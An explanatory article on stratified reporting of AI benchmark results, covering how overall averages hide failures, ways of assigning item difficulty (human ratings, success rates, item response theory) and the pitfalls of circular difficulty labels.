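# Reporting benchmark results by difficulty and by input range

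## How an average score can hide a failure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, called items, that researchers use to measure how well an AI system does a task. The items may be exam questions for a language model, street photographs in which a detector has to find the pedestrians, or a stretch of past weather that a forecasting system has to predict from earlier data. Evaluators score the system's output on every item and then, in most cases, publish one number for the whole set. For tests with right and wrong answers, that number is usually accuracy, which *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes as the proportion of items with a correct output.

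A single score makes systems easy to rank, but it doesn't show where the errors occur. A detector can find nearly every pedestrian close to the car, miss most of those far away, and still have a fairly good average. Stratified reporting addresses this by giving a separate score for each group of similar items, with or without the overall average.

A group of this kind is a stratum (plural strata). Before scoring, evaluators assign each item to exactly one stratum. Strata can be difficulty levels, such as easy, medium and hard, or intervals, called bins, of an input range or outcome range. The input range is the span of some measurable property of the input, such as the distance to an object or the number of objects in a picture. The outcome range is the span of the true value that the system has to predict, such as tomorrow's temperature or a patient's heart rate. Users can often measure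 the input before relying on the system, but they can't measure a future outcome such as tomorrow's temperature in advance.

### The overall score as a weighted sum

An invented benchmark has 1,000 questions: 700 easy, 200 medium and 100 hard. Two models, A and B, answer all of them.

| Stratum | Items | Share of items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 0.7 | 96% | 90% |
| Medium | 200 | 0.2 | 70% | 72% |
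| Hard | 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 48% |
| Average over all items | 1,000 | | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Average of the three stratum scores | | | 58.7% | 70.0% |

Model A gets 672 easy, 140 medium and 10 hard questions right. Model B gets 630, 144 and 48. Both totals come to 822, so a leaderboard that shows only the overall score would list the models as tied. On the hard questions, B is right almost five times as often. (A score on 100 items has a sizeable margin of error, but not one that could account for 38 points.)

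The arithmetic behind the tie is general. Suppose a benchmark has n items, of which n_k belong to stratum k, and let s_k be the average score in that stratum. The points earned in stratum k are then n_k × s_k. Adding these up over all strata and dividing by n gives the overall score:

S = Σ w_k s_k, where w_k = n_k / n

The weight w_k is the stratum's share of the items, and the weights add up to 1. For model A the sum is 0.7 × 96 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 67.2 + 14 + 1 = 82.2. For model B it is 63 + 14.4 + 4.8, which is also 82.2. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses the same identity for language-model benchmarks and likewise requires that the groups cover every item and do not overlap.

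An average over all items, with these weights, is a micro-average. A macro-average is the plain average of the stratum scores, so each of K strata has weight 1/K regardless of its size. In the example, this makes one hard question count as much as seven easy ones, and B is more than 11 points ahead. Weights can also be based on the intended use, for example. The choice can matter a good deal when one group is very large. *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, a 2026 paper on robot hands that must avoid a forbidden part of an object, sorts 2,793 test cases into 27 strata. It gives macro-averages as its main results because its micro-averages largely reflect a single category of object.

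A macro-average can still hide a failure. Model A would have the same 58.7% if it had scored 58%, 59% and 59% on the three levels, so a reader cannot tell from the average whether A was mediocre on every level or did very badly on the hard questions.

The identity holds as stated only for scores that are themselves averages over items, such as accuracy or mean absolute error. For root-mean-square error, the square of the overall value is the weighted sum of the squared stratum values. Precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, needs weights based on the number of alarms in each stratum instead of the number of items. For some scores, no weights work. *aggmetrics* (2026), which describes a software package for combining classification scores, gives the example of the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predicted and true classes. Its value over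 the pooled data can lie outside the range of the values for the separate classes. Evaluators can still compute such a score for every stratum, but they should not expect a weighted average of the stratum scores to equal the overall score.

### Who sets the weights

The person who builds the benchmark sets w_k, often without meaning to. In the invented example, easy questions could have ended up with seven times the weight of hard ones because they took less effort to write, or because the builder's source contained more of them.

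SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix reported problems in open-source software, is an example of how an average can hide a failure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that 850 of the benchmark's 2,294 problems come from just one of its 12 software projects, the web framework Django. Django therefore has 37% of the weight in the average score, whereas an equal split would give each project about 8%. The weights by difficulty are also uneven in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human annotators checked. The annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the fixes and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. According to Epoch AI, they put only three problems above four hours. A system that solved all three would score 0.6 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical system that solved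 none.

Such weighting is common. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and compared each with an even spread from easiest to hardest. In 10 of the 25, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. An uneven spread is a problem when nobody has checked for it, but it is not a defect in itself, as the paper points out, because a benchmark's users may care mostly about one part of the range.

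### Three ways an average misleads

A small stratum has little effect on the overall score. If the score on stratum k changes and the others stay the same, the overall score changes by that amount times the stratum's weight, w_k. If model A failed the ten hard questions it now gets right, its overall score would fall from 82.2% to 81.2%, a drop most readers would overlook.

The identity also gives a lower bound on the score in any stratum. If the overall score is S, written as a fraction, a stratum with share w of the items must score at least (S − (1 − w)) / w, which is its score when every other item is correct. For a stratum holding a tenth of the items, an overall score of 95% guarantees at least 50% there, but an overall score of 90% or less guarantees nothing, because the system may have failed every item in the stratum. By the same formula, a benchmark score of 99% is compatible with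 total failure on 1% of the items. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, warn about this case because errors on rare inputs can do the most harm. When the strata are groups of people, the average most easily hides the results of the smallest groups, so *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that researchers report the worst group's performance alongside the average.

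**Gains and losses cancel.** Suppose model B is an update of model A that lowers the score on easy questions by 6 points and raises it by 2 on medium questions and 38 on hard ones. Weighted by each group's share of the questions, these changes are −4.2, +0.4 and +3.8, which sum to zero. A developer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the update had done nothing, although at least 84 of the 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Errors on easy questions rose from 28 to 70, so someone who asks mainly easy questions has good reason to prefer model A.

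Gains and losses can also cancel within a stratum, because its score is an average too. The 2-point gain on medium questions may come from four newly correct answers, or from 30 newly correct and 26 newly wrong. Splitting the results makes cancellation easier to see but doesn't rule it out.

**The benchmark's difficulty mix may differ from the user's.** The benchmark is 70% easy, 20% medium and 10% hard, but a user's own questions may be split quite differently. Suppose each model performs on a user's questions as it did on benchmark questions of the same level. At a help desk where 90% of the questions are easy, 5% medium and 5% hard, A will be right 90.4% of the time and B 87.0%. For a research team whose questions are 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard, A will be right 45.2% of the time and B 63.6%. A is therefore the better choice for the help desk and B for the research team, even though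 the two models tie on the benchmark.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, describes a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, with the long spans less safe. An engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Both averages are correct, but the walker bears the risk, and the engineer's average understates how much of the walk is on the less safe spans.

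Benchmarks for AI systems meant to do people's jobs differ greatly from the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with the US labour market and finds the tasks concentrated on programming, while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. Differences in the mix of cases can also distort comparisons between test sets. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether language models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, using cases from several sources. Models did best on the cases from HealthBench, with a mean accuracy of 79.4%. But 75.2% of those cases are emergencies, which models classify with the fewest errors, so some of the high score reflects the large share of emergencies.

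### When an average is enough

None of this makes the overall score useless. A user who has to choose between systems wants to know, roughly, what their errors will cost. Let u_k be the share of stratum k in actual use and c_k the cost of one error there. The expected cost per question is then

C = Σ u_k c_k (1 − s_k)

If the benchmark's weights match the use, so that u_k = w_k, and every error has the same cost c, the formula simplifies to C = c(1 − S). The system with the higher average then has the lower cost, and two systems with the same average are equally good for the purpose. This again assumes that the items in each stratum resemble those the user will meet. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) lists the first two conditions, which it calls test data validity and equivalent failures, among six assumptions people make when they treat accuracy as a measure of fitness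 for use.

Two models with the same average score can differ in how severe their errors are, even when the benchmark has the right mix of questions. Models A and B each make 178 errors on the invented benchmark. Suppose an error on an easy or medium question has a severity of 1 and an error on a hard one has a severity of 10. Model A's errors then total 988 and model B's total 646. The average ranks models correctly by total severity if the products u_k c_k are proportional to w_k, so a builder may deliberately include extra items of a rare kind on which errors are severe. This is sound as long as the builder states it, because the score no longer estimates how often the system will be right.

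The weights sometimes matter little. A system that scores the same on every stratum gets the same average under any weights, and rankings can be stable even when scores vary between strata. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for AI models of genomic data, has 100 tasks in 13 categories of very unequal size. It ranks 40 models in nearly the same order by micro-average and by macro-average, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean identical order.

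But finding this out requires computing the scores both ways, which can't be done from the overall score alone. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare publishing only an aggregate score to reporting a single exam average without the answers to the individual questions. A reader who wants to check the weights needs the result on each item and a label that places the item in a stratum. For a property such as distance, the label comes from a measurement. Difficulty is harder to label, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model, and vice versa.

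## Assigning a difficulty to each test item

Evaluators have to infer an item's difficulty from expert judgement, people's results, the structure of the task or the answers of other AI systems. These sources often give different ratings, so "hard" means little in a report unless the evaluators state how they assigned it.

### Judgements by authors and annotators

The easiest difficulty label to obtain is one the item already has. MATH, a widely used collection of competition mathematics problems, comes with levels from 1 to 5, which follow the ratings of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a training site for competitors. Such a level reflects how hard a problem looks to someone who knows the subject and the usual contestants. Where no ratings exist, experts need some time to assign them. A rater who judges difficulty correctly for contestants can still misjudge it for models. *RIDE* (2025) compares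 human ratings on the AoPS scale with difficulties estimated from the answers of 35 language models. The rank correlation between them is only 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical orderings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

The time labels on SWE-bench Verified are judgements too, since the annotators did not time anyone making the fixes. Time has a natural unit, which makes tasks of different kinds comparable. But a task can take a long time without being difficult, and the categories are so wide that most of the benchmark falls into the two shortest.

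Real timings take more work to collect, and they help only if the times vary between questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) had four people attempt each of 315 short questions and recorded how long they took. The median was 1.5 minutes, and the middle half of the questions took between 1 and 2.5 minutes. Differences that small are weak evidence of which question is harder.

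### Human success rates

The share of people who solve an item measures its difficulty for those people without relying on anyone's opinion, but a precise measurement requires many answers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) uses 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). More than 300 medical students had answered each question in field tests, for a total of over 200,000 answers.

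Kelly and colleagues' study tested each question on four people, which is enough to discard questions that many people fail but not to rank the rest by difficulty. If 90% of people can solve a question, all four will solve it only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so about a third of such questions will look harder than they are. The standard error of the measured success rate for these questions is 15 percentage points with four people and 1.7 points with 300.

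A success rate also depends on who took the test. A pharmacology question that 80% of medical students solve may defeat nearly everyone else.

### Features of the task

A third approach is to compute difficulty from features of the task itself, once it is known which features matter. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for visual puzzles meant to tell people from bots. Its difficulty score is a weighted sum of puzzle features, with weights fitted to people's response times in a pilot study. The paper then divides the scores into easy, medium and hard. After the pilot, labelling more puzzles takes almost no extra work.

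*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) tried to predict difficulty on a much larger scale, using 45,769 software repair tasks from 1,553 code repositories. A single agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task 4.8 times on average. It solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 17.7% on some but not all attempts, and 32.5% on none. The researchers described each task by 54 features of the known correct fix, the repository and the wording of the request. They trained statistical models on 80% of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

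The best models correctly ranked 86.3% of pairs in which the agent had solved one task at least once and had never solved the other (an AUC of 0.863, where guessing gives 0.5). They explained 41% of the variation in the agent's pass rate. Features of the fix alone gave an AUC of 0.846 and features of the repository alone 0.839, but the wording of the request alone gave only 0.599. Tasks tended to be harder when the fix deleted many lines or consisted of many separate edits far apart.

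That is impressive for a label that needs no new runs, but most of the useful features of the fix come from a known solution, so nobody can compute them for an unsolved problem. The labels also describe difficulty for only one agent, and Al-Haque and Johnson point out that an agent that searches a repository differently may have trouble on different tasks. The accuracy may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers split the data by task. With about 29 tasks per repository, the same repository can supply both training and test tasks, so the repository features may partly have served to identify projects in which the agent did well. A test on entirely new repositories would settle this.

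### Answers from a pool of models

Evaluators who want to know what is hard for AI systems can also run a group of models, called a pool, on every item and count the failures. This requires only computing time, but an item's failure rate depends on which models are in the pool.

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, separates the difficulty of an item from the ability of whoever tried it. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b on the same scale:

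P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A model of ability 1 has a σ(1) = 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0, and a σ(−1) = 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. Only the difference between ability θ and difficulty b matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged. Evaluators therefore fix the zero point by convention.

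The formula shows how misleading raw failure rates can be. Here are the expected failure rates for two items and two invented pools of three models each:

| Item | Weak pool (abilities −2, −1, 0) | Strong pool (abilities 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0 | 70% | 15% |
| Difficulty 2 | 94% | 50% |

An evaluator who tried the first item on the weak pool and the second on the strong pool would see failure rates of 70% and 50%, and would wrongly rank the first item as harder.

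In practice nobody knows the abilities beforehand, so the fitting procedure estimates them together with the difficulties. If the abilities were known, the best-fitting b would be the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. For the item of difficulty 0, the weak pool should give 0.89 correct answers out of three and the strong pool 2.56. Fitting b to either count gives b = 0. The same reasoning gives each model's ability from the difficulties of the items it solved. The two pools must share some models or items, because otherwise a low score could equally mean weak models or hard items.

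When every model has tried every item equally often, one-parameter IRT puts the items in the same order as raw failure rate, because it uses only an item's total of correct answers to estimate b. The spacing between items does change. *RIDE* finds that raw error rates and IRT difficulties correlate about equally well with human ratings.

Two common extensions each add a parameter. The first accounts for multiple-choice tests, where a model that doesn't know the answer may still guess it with probability g. The formula becomes P(correct) = g + (1 − g)σ(θ − b). With four options (g = 0.25), this raises the 27% above to 45%. The second, called the two-parameter model, is σ(a(θ − b)). It gives each item a discrimination a, which is high if the item sharply separates strong models from weak ones.

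### Choosing the pool and checking the fit

Sun and colleagues, who used IRT difficulties to audit 25 benchmarks, describe in unusual detail how they fitted them. For the 21 benchmarks that do not involve agents, they wanted models of widely differing ability, so they divided the public leaderboard Text Arena into ten bands of equal width and drew one model at random from each. They then added one model from the top of the leaderboard and one from the bottom. The 12 models have between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters.

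Each model attempted every item 32 times in four short mathematics contests of 30 or 40 problems, eight times in four longer mathematics benchmarks, and four times in the other 13. For the four agentic benchmarks, which usually require stronger models, the researchers instead used published results from 15 to 66 proprietary models, with one attempt per item.

The researchers ran four checks on the answers before fitting. Two tested whether the results were informative, which they would not be if nearly every model solved everything or nothing. The other two counted reversals: how often a generally stronger model did worse on an item than a weaker one, and how often a model did worse on a generally easier item than on a harder one. The researchers allowed up to 30% of each. After fitting, three more checks tested whether the estimates had stabilized. All 25 benchmarks passed all seven checks,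 though some only just. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, both reversal rates were about 26%, so a single difficulty scale describes that benchmark only roughly.

Sun and colleagues also removed each of the 12 models in turn and estimated the difficulties again. The new estimates always correlated with the originals at 0.91 or more, which suggests that no single model has much influence. But a high correlation is expected when the two sets of estimates share 11 models, and it doesn't show that a different pool would give the same difficulties. *RIDE* offers some evidence that the choice of pool matters. When it used only 11 models from one family, Qwen, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.34 to 0.28.

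The simpler model did better than the two-parameter model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, by a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. On the other four, the two-parameter fits had numerical problems.

A pool of models cannot measure difficulty beyond its own range, even with more checking. If all 12 models fail two items on every attempt, the data cannot show which is harder, even though a stronger model might solve one of them routinely.

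### Circular labels

Difficulty labels derived from a pool of models are misleading when evaluators use them to score the same models. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 65% chance on each of another 500. On one run it will fail about 200 questions, 25 of the first kind and 175 of the second. An evaluator who labels those 200 as hard can then report that the model scores 0% on hard questions, which is true by construction. If the model tried them again, it would get about 69% right, compared with 80% on the full set. The 200 questions are therefore harder than average by about 11 points, not the 80 that the reported score implies. A second model with the same chances on every question would also score about 69% on them and would appear to be far ahead of the first.

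Statisticians call this recovery regression to the mean. It appears whenever people select items by a noisy measurement and then measure them again. *Phantom Gains* (2026), on measuring self-improvement in AI models, selects problems that a model solved in 25% to 75% of eight tries. With 128 fresh tries, the average solve rate rose only from 52% to 55%, but fewer problems than intended had solve rates near the middle. The paper removes this bias by using the fresh measurement as its baseline.

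*Humanity's First Exam* shows how quickly a label of this sort can lose its meaning. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five best of 18 models tested later answered 96% to 98% of the final questions correctly on a single try, and the weakest answered 69%. Chance probably explains part of these high scores. If all five original models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of their 20 attempts would still fail 64% of the time, so the filter keeps many questions that every model usually gets right. Progress must also explain part of the scores, because 16 of the 18 models came out after data collection ended. None of the five original models is among the 18, so these results don't show how much each effect contributed.

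The human scores have the same problem. The four people tested got 80.3% of the answers right on the 315 candidate questions and 90.8% on the 136 that Kelly and colleagues kept. One condition for keeping a question was that at least three of these four people had solved it, so a new group would probably score a little lower on the 136.

How much a model outside the filtering pool gains relative to the pool varies. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) started with 2,665 questions about Taiwan and published the 1,696 that at least one of seven models had missed. The seven models averaged 73.2% on the full set and 57.9% on the published set. An eighth model fell from 72.0% to 59.0%, moving from slightly below the seven models' average to slightly above it. The seven had, by definition, answered all 969 discarded questions correctly. The eighth gained little on them because it had also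 answered about 95% of those questions correctly, as its two scores imply.

Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a model's own vote on which hard items to keep can penalize the model but never help it, provided that the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose four models vote and the builder keeps an item if fewer than two solve it. Model A's answer matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the item, in which case the item is kept if A fails and removed if A solves it. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li found that the penalty extended to the voters' answers in a different prompt format. When half of the voters came from one model family, other models in that family were at a modest disadvantage even though they had not voted.

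The effect can be much larger when a filter targets a single model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language-understanding datasets against each of 18 models in turn. Their algorithm trains simple classifiers on the chosen model's internal representations and discards the examples they get right. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering against one of the strongest models. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when the filter model shared their pretrained base, and none rose. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter, though this may be partly noise, since small differences can reorder models once all their scores are close to chance.

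Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Some items look hard because they are ambiguous or because the answer key is wrong. A wrong key is especially bad because a model that gives the right answer is marked as failing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. When every model fails an item, evaluators should have someone check the key before they label the item very hard.

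To avoid circularity, evaluators should use one set of answers to assign the difficulty labels and another to compute the scores. The answers used for labeling should preferably come from models that are neither in the pool nor closely related to models in it.

### How far human and model difficulty agree

Difficulty for humans would avoid this circularity if it matched difficulty for models, but the two are only weakly correlated. Li and colleagues fitted a one-parameter IRT model to the answers of 21 language models and compared its difficulty estimates with those from student field tests. The rank correlation was 0.13 for the USMLE questions, about 0.3 for English reading and for SAT reading and writing, and 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

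On the medical questions, difficulty for students had a correlation of 0.13 with difficulty for models. Over 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students, compared with 76% of all the medical questions, so a question's difficulty for students is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. The correlation is weak partly because nearly every model solves most of the questions, which leaves little variation in difficulty to rank. Models' estimates of how hard students would find a question were no substitute for field tests. Their average correlation with the student results was 0.28, and the best model reached 0.44.

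Models also miss some questions that most people get right. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a Japanese quiz question with the answer "lantern", which 67% of people got right and GPT-4o often missed. Kelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of question, meaning that models tended to do better on the types people found harder. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, and did well on counting objects in pictures, which was one of the types models did worst on.

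The selection of questions may exaggerate that reversal, because every candidate question had to make some model fail. For a type of question that models find easy, the writers may have needed trickier examples, which would have been harder for people too. Li and colleagues used existing exams, so their results do not have this problem. They suggest a weak positive relationship, at least for exam questions, that is somewhat stronger in mathematics than in medicine.

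### Checking a label

Before evaluators group test items by difficulty label, they should check that accuracy falls as the labelled difficulty rises, including for models that were not used to set the labels. If the labels come from the results of a pool of models, the pool's own accuracy will always fall in this way because the labels are based on it, so the check needs other models.

Labels that people or rules assign can fail the first test. *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a benchmark of Persian exam questions, has five levels from easy to difficult. On one group of questions GPT-4o scored 86%, 58%, 67%, 52% and 50%. The scores trend downward, but GPT-4o did better on "medium" questions than on "relatively easy" ones. In the humanities it scored 40% on easy questions and 100% on relatively easy ones, which suggests that those levels contain only a few questions each. In both cases it would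 be sensible to merge neighbouring levels.

Items labeled hard can also be only slightly harder for models than the test as a whole. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the steps of medical reasoning, includes a "hard subset" of 700 samples chosen by a rule. Nine models scored on average 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test, and one did not score lower at all. *MedPRMBench* describes the subset as not uniformly harder.

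For the second test, evaluators can leave out one model at a time, assign the labels from the remaining models and score the one left out. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* does this for its selection of questions and finds that the left-out models keep the same ranking as on the full set. Evaluators can also wait for new models. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) estimates difficulty levels for SWE-bench tasks from a single run and checks them against all the remaining runs in two collections of results. The order of the levels never reversed, although individual tasks went from failed to solved as models improved. Labels can therefore be good enough to sort items into a few strata even if they are unreliable for individual items.

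A label that fails these tests is not always wrong. Someone who wants to know how much human work a system can take over still needs strata based on human hours, even if accuracy is the same in all of them. In that case, "short" and "long" would be clearer names for the strata than "easy" and "hard".

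## Reporting results by difficulty level

Once every item has a difficulty label, evaluators can check how many items fall at each level, because a benchmark can't show much about levels where it has few or no items. They can then report accuracy for each level or plot it as a curve.

### How the items spread over difficulty

A histogram of the item difficulties is a good start. Sun and colleagues used IRT to estimate item difficulties for 25 benchmarks, and they add two numbers to the histogram. They rescale each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest.

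One number is the Wasserstein distance between the benchmark's difficulties and a chosen distribution, such as the mix that users are likely to meet. This is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match that distribution, if they moved as little as possible. For an even spread the calculation is simple. Sort the n items from easiest to hardest and compare the difficulty of the i-th item, z_i, with the evenly spaced point u_i = (i − ½) / n:

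W = (1/n) Σ |z_i − u_i|

Here is an invented benchmark of five questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Evenly spaced point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The distances add up to 1.1, so W = 1.1 / 5 = 0.22.

W limits how far the choice of questions can distort a comparison. Sun and colleagues prove that if one model's lead over another changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, its lead on the benchmark differs from its lead under the chosen distribution by at most L × W. If the benchmark lead is larger than L × W, the same model leads under both.

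For example, suppose model C trails model D by 20 points on the easiest questions and leads by 30 on the hardest, and the gap changes linearly with difficulty. Then L is 50 points and L × W is 11 points. On the five questions above, C trails by 4 points on average. On five evenly spaced questions, it would lead by 5. This 9-point shift is within the 11-point bound, and it reverses the ranking. Nobody knows L beforehand, so evaluators have to estimate it from the models' scores at different difficulties.

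W is also sensitive to outliers, because the easiest and hardest items set the ends of the scale. Removing question 5 would spread the other four questions across the whole scale and lower W from 0.22 to 0.08.

The other number is the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties, which in the example is 0.7, between questions 4 and 5. If an update raised a model's success rate from 40% to 80% on all questions with difficulties between 0.35 and 0.95, its expected score on this benchmark would not change. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to an interval no wider than the largest gap can go undetected by any test, however often the model repeats the questions. If the interval is wider than the gap, at least one question must fall inside it, and enough repeated attempts will reveal the improvement.

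The number of attempts needed can be large. For a 30-question benchmark, a 30-point improvement on one question and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the bound in the proof guarantees a 90% chance of detection only with at least 364 attempts per question both before and after the update, though fewer may be enough in practice. The evaluator also has to compare the results question by question, since a 30-point rise on one question moves the benchmark average by only one point.

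Both proofs allow a system's strengths to vary with difficulty in ways that one-parameter IRT, the source of the difficulty estimates, rules out. One-parameter IRT gives each system a single ability, so the stronger of two systems is ahead at every difficulty, and any improvement raises a system's scores at every difficulty. Reversed rankings and hidden improvements can occur only when real systems depart from this pattern. A large W or a large gap is therefore a sign that these problems may be present, and evaluators need the scores at each level to find out whether they are.

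### What the audit found

Ten benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was the furthest at 0.178, and MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, was at 0.164. If a lead changes by at most 50 points over the scale, as in the example, a lead of up to 8 points on MATH-500 could reverse under an even spread.

Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. Developers often track a model's progress during training with AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Its five largest gaps together cover 50% of the scale, but small benchmarks have large gaps by chance. If 28 questions fell at random between the easiest and the hardest, the five largest gaps would cover about 46% of the scale on average, so AIME24 is only slightly worse than a random set of its size. The programming benchmark HumanEval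 is a clearer case, with a largest gap of 0.165, compared with about 0.035 for a random set of the same size (164 questions).

The largest gap is less certain than the distance W. Sun and colleagues recalculated both for many sets of difficulties that fitted the models' answers about equally well. The standard deviation was typically 0.011 for W and 0.017 to 0.041 for the largest gap. A benchmark with a gap just above 0.10, such as CORE-Bench Hard at 0.113, might therefore have a true gap below 0.10.

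To see whether the spread of difficulty affects rankings, the researchers removed items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks until the remaining items were spread more evenly. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking by average score on the other seven benchmarks. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The correlation didn't change on three benchmarks. The mix of difficulties can therefore affect a benchmark's rankings considerably, but often has little effect.

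Gaps are easier to repair than a lopsided distribution, because a few new items can be enough. Sun and colleagues' method, BenchFill, tries to create items whose difficulty falls in the middle of a gap. A language model rewrites existing items of about the right difficulty, the original pool of models attempts the new versions, and IRT estimates their difficulty. The versions closest to the target are rewritten in the next round, for up to eight rounds, and human experts check the final choice. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. The best possible placement would have reduced it by 35%, and the same number of rewrites without the guided search reduced it by 18%.

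The new items' estimated difficulties were within 0.005 of their targets on average. This overstates the precision, because BenchFill keeps the version whose estimate is closest to the target, and regression to the mean implies that the true difficulties tend to be further away.

### One score per level

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, ran an experiment in which models with nearly the same average differed by level. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort problems from MATH into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule (level 1) to reasoning from axioms (level 5). These are not the AoPS levels that come with the dataset. The researchers then made five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained each on one level with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They tested every copy on all five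 levels:

| Trained on | Score on level 1 | Score on level 2 | Score on level 3 | Score on level 4 | Score on level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 97.0% | 90.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 52.0% | 78.6% |
| Level 2 | 94.0% | 91.5% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 79.6% |
| Level 3 | 95.5% | 91.0% | 83.5% | 72.5% | 56.5% | 79.8% |
| Level 4 | 93.5% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |
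| Level 5 | 94.5% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 73.0% | 64.0% | 80.1% |
| No extra training | 95.5% | 87.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 52.0% | 77.1% |
| Specialist's lead over the mean of the other four, in points | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 9.1 | |

(The paper prints an average of 77.6% for the model without extra training, but its five scores average 77.1%.)

The five specialists' averages lie within 1.5 points of each other, but on level 5 the model trained on that level leads the others by 9.1 points on average. It scores 12 points higher there than the level 1 specialist, but level 5 counts for only a fifth of the average, and small losses on levels 1 and 4 offset part of the gain. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern more weakly. Its averages ranged from 71.5% to 72.5%, and the specialist's lead grew from 1.5 points on level 1 to 4.9 on level 5.

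A serious limitation of the experiment is that it used the same questions for training and testing. Each specialist was trained on the questions at its own level, so its lead there includes any gain from memorization.

Chen and colleagues also took the models trained on single levels and tested them on new questions, with an equal number from each level. On level 5, the larger model's specialist led by only 1.9 points. That is less than one question, since the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would with 40 questions per level. The smaller model's specialist still led by 7.5 points, but its averages were no longer similar, ranging from 72.0% for the models trained on levels 1 and 2 to 78.5% for those trained on levels 4 and 5. The researchers also used this test to choose which stage of training to keep, so the scores are probably a little too high.

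The results therefore show that scores at each difficulty level can differ quite a bit even when the averages are nearly equal. The evidence that this happens on unseen questions is weaker, and the results come from one dataset and two small models of the same family.

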